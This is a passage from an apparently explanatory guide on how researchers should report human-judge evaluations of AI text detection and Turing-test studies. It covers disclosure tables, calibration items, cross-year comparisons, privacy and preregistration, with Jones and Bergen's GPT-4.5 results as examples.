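The table shows what a report should disclose, using an invented test as an example. In the test, each judge read 40 short news articles, half of them written by AI, and decided whether AI had written each article.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and dates | US adults from an online panel, 2–6 November 2026; 262 started and 22 failed attention checks |
| Judges and verdicts | 240 judges, 40 verdicts each |
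| LLM familiarity, by task | 74 use LLMs at least weekly for writing, 53 only for other tasks, 113 less often |
| Domain expertise | 14 have worked as journalists or editors |
| Training and feedback | Two practice articles with answers; no feedback during the test |
| Time and pay | No time limit; typically 70 seconds per article; $12 each |
| AI help | Forbidden, with copying blocked; 9 judges admitted using AI, and leaving them out lowers accuracy from 60% to 59% |
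| Results by group | Weekly LLM writers called 70% of AI articles and 30% of human articles AI; for everyone else, 55% and 45% |
| Spread between judges | The middle 80% of judges scored between 47% and 75%; five scored at least 90% |

A report that gave only the average accuracy of 60% would leave out both the advantage of people who write with LLMs and the five high scorers, who might be able to detect AI text reliably. The researchers could check whether those five can by testing them again on new articles.

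Self-reported experience helps readers see who took part, but measured skill on calibration items is a better basis for comparing or adjusting results. In the study of Taiwanese teachers, people's ratings of their own AI skills barely matched their test scores. Judges may also exaggerate their experience if it qualifies them for paid work. The meaning of their answers also changes over time, since using a chatbot every week was unusual in early 2023 but is much less so now. Scores on the same ten texts are easier to compare between years, but they only measure skill with that kind of text, so evaluators should include texts from recent models as well as old ones.

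The calibration items must be separate from the main test. If all 240 judges in the example had guessed, the top-scoring tenth would still have averaged about 64% on their 40 articles. They would average 50% on new articles, so a report that gave 64% as the accuracy of "skilled judges" would be measuring luck.

### Rewriting a headline

"GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test" leaves out who the judges were and what they did. A more accurate summary of Jones and Bergen's experiment would be:

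In a study reported in 2025, GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. In five-minute text conversations, psychology students at UC San Diego picked it over a real person as the human 69% of the time, and paid online participants did so 76% of the time.

This is too long for a newspaper headline, but it would fit in an abstract or the first paragraph of an article. A shorter version could be "Most students mistook a role-playing GPT-4.5 for a human in five-minute chats in 2025". Mention of the persona prompt belongs even in the short version, because without it the students picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 28% of the time.

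The best date to give is the date of the judging, because a publication date can mislead readers about which model and which judges a result describes. For example, the final version of this study came out in 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

### Comparing results from different years

The International Network recommends that evaluators keep the scoring criteria and graders the same when comparing models. This is hard with human judges, because their skills and standards can change between tests. A difference in results between years is therefore good evidence about the systems only if both tests include something unchanged, such as a frozen model or a set of saved outputs.

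Jones and Bergen's results show why a report should describe its judges. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 76% of its games against Prolific workers, and GPT-5 won 59% in a later replication, where the games were three times as long and the interrogators were different. Llama, which took part both times, fell from 65% to 56%. So roughly half of the 17-point gap between the GPT models may have come from the longer games or the different interrogators, rather than from GPT-5 being worse at imitating people, though all these figures have wide margins of error.

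Evaluators should repeat a test instead of relying on the old result when:

- the developer has changed the model or its hidden instructions, or the new claim involves a different prompt
- the new claim is about people whom the original panel didn't represent
- similar judges now score differently on the same calibration items
- the original judges did no better than chance, and someone has since found a clue or a judge that does
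- a small change in the result would reverse a decision that depends on it.

There is no good evidence for giving results a fixed expiry date. A cheaper check is to have a new panel judge some of the saved outputs, but a small panel can reveal only a large change. If judges' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the margin of error for comparing two panels of 20 people is about 7.5 points. With two panels of 100, it falls to about 3.3 points.

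Saved outputs are less useful when the test is a conversation, because a new interrogator would ask different questions. New judges can read the old transcripts, but reading them is a different task from asking the questions. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the original test, and claims about it should be in the past tense.

### Cost, privacy and small groups

Detailed reporting takes time. Shimorina and Belz (2022) called the burden of completing their datasheet "substantial", and Belz and Thomson agree but say it falls considerably with each use. A nine-row table is much shorter than the datasheet, and researchers already know most of what goes in it. Calibration items take more time and money. In the invented test, ten extra texts per judge would add a quarter to the judging time and, at the same rate of pay, $720 to a bill of $2,880.

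Details about judges can also identify them, especially on a small panel, such as five specialists from one hospital. McCaslin and colleagues let reports leave out information that would identify individual graders. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for more demographic detail by collecting sensitive data they don't need. Even a judge's familiarity with LLMs can be sensitive if their employer forbids AI.

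Broad categories avoid most of this risk, since readers can learn that a judge writes with LLMs every week without learning the judge's age or job title. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details would be dangerous to publish, developers show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. The same arrangement could protect judges' identities.

Small groups give imprecise results. With the same variation between judges as before, the average for five specialists would have a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 specialists. Researchers should publish the margin and avoid claiming differences that the data can't support. They should still report results for small groups, because later researchers could combine the figures from several studies.

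Reporting by group also gives researchers more chances to find a flattering result. If they compare judges in 20 unrelated ways and none of them matters, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A company could also advertise only the result from the panel that liked its model best.

Researchers can guard against this by naming the groups before they collect verdicts. Belz and Thomson recommend completing their form as part of preregistration, in which researchers put their plan on record before the experiment. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists preregistration questions that include the judges' type, training and background. Researchers can still look at other groupings afterwards if they label them as exploratory and publish every comparison they tried. When Jones and Bergen's registered prediction about knowledgeable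 interrogators failed in 2024, for example, readers could see that the exploratory result from 2023 had not held up.
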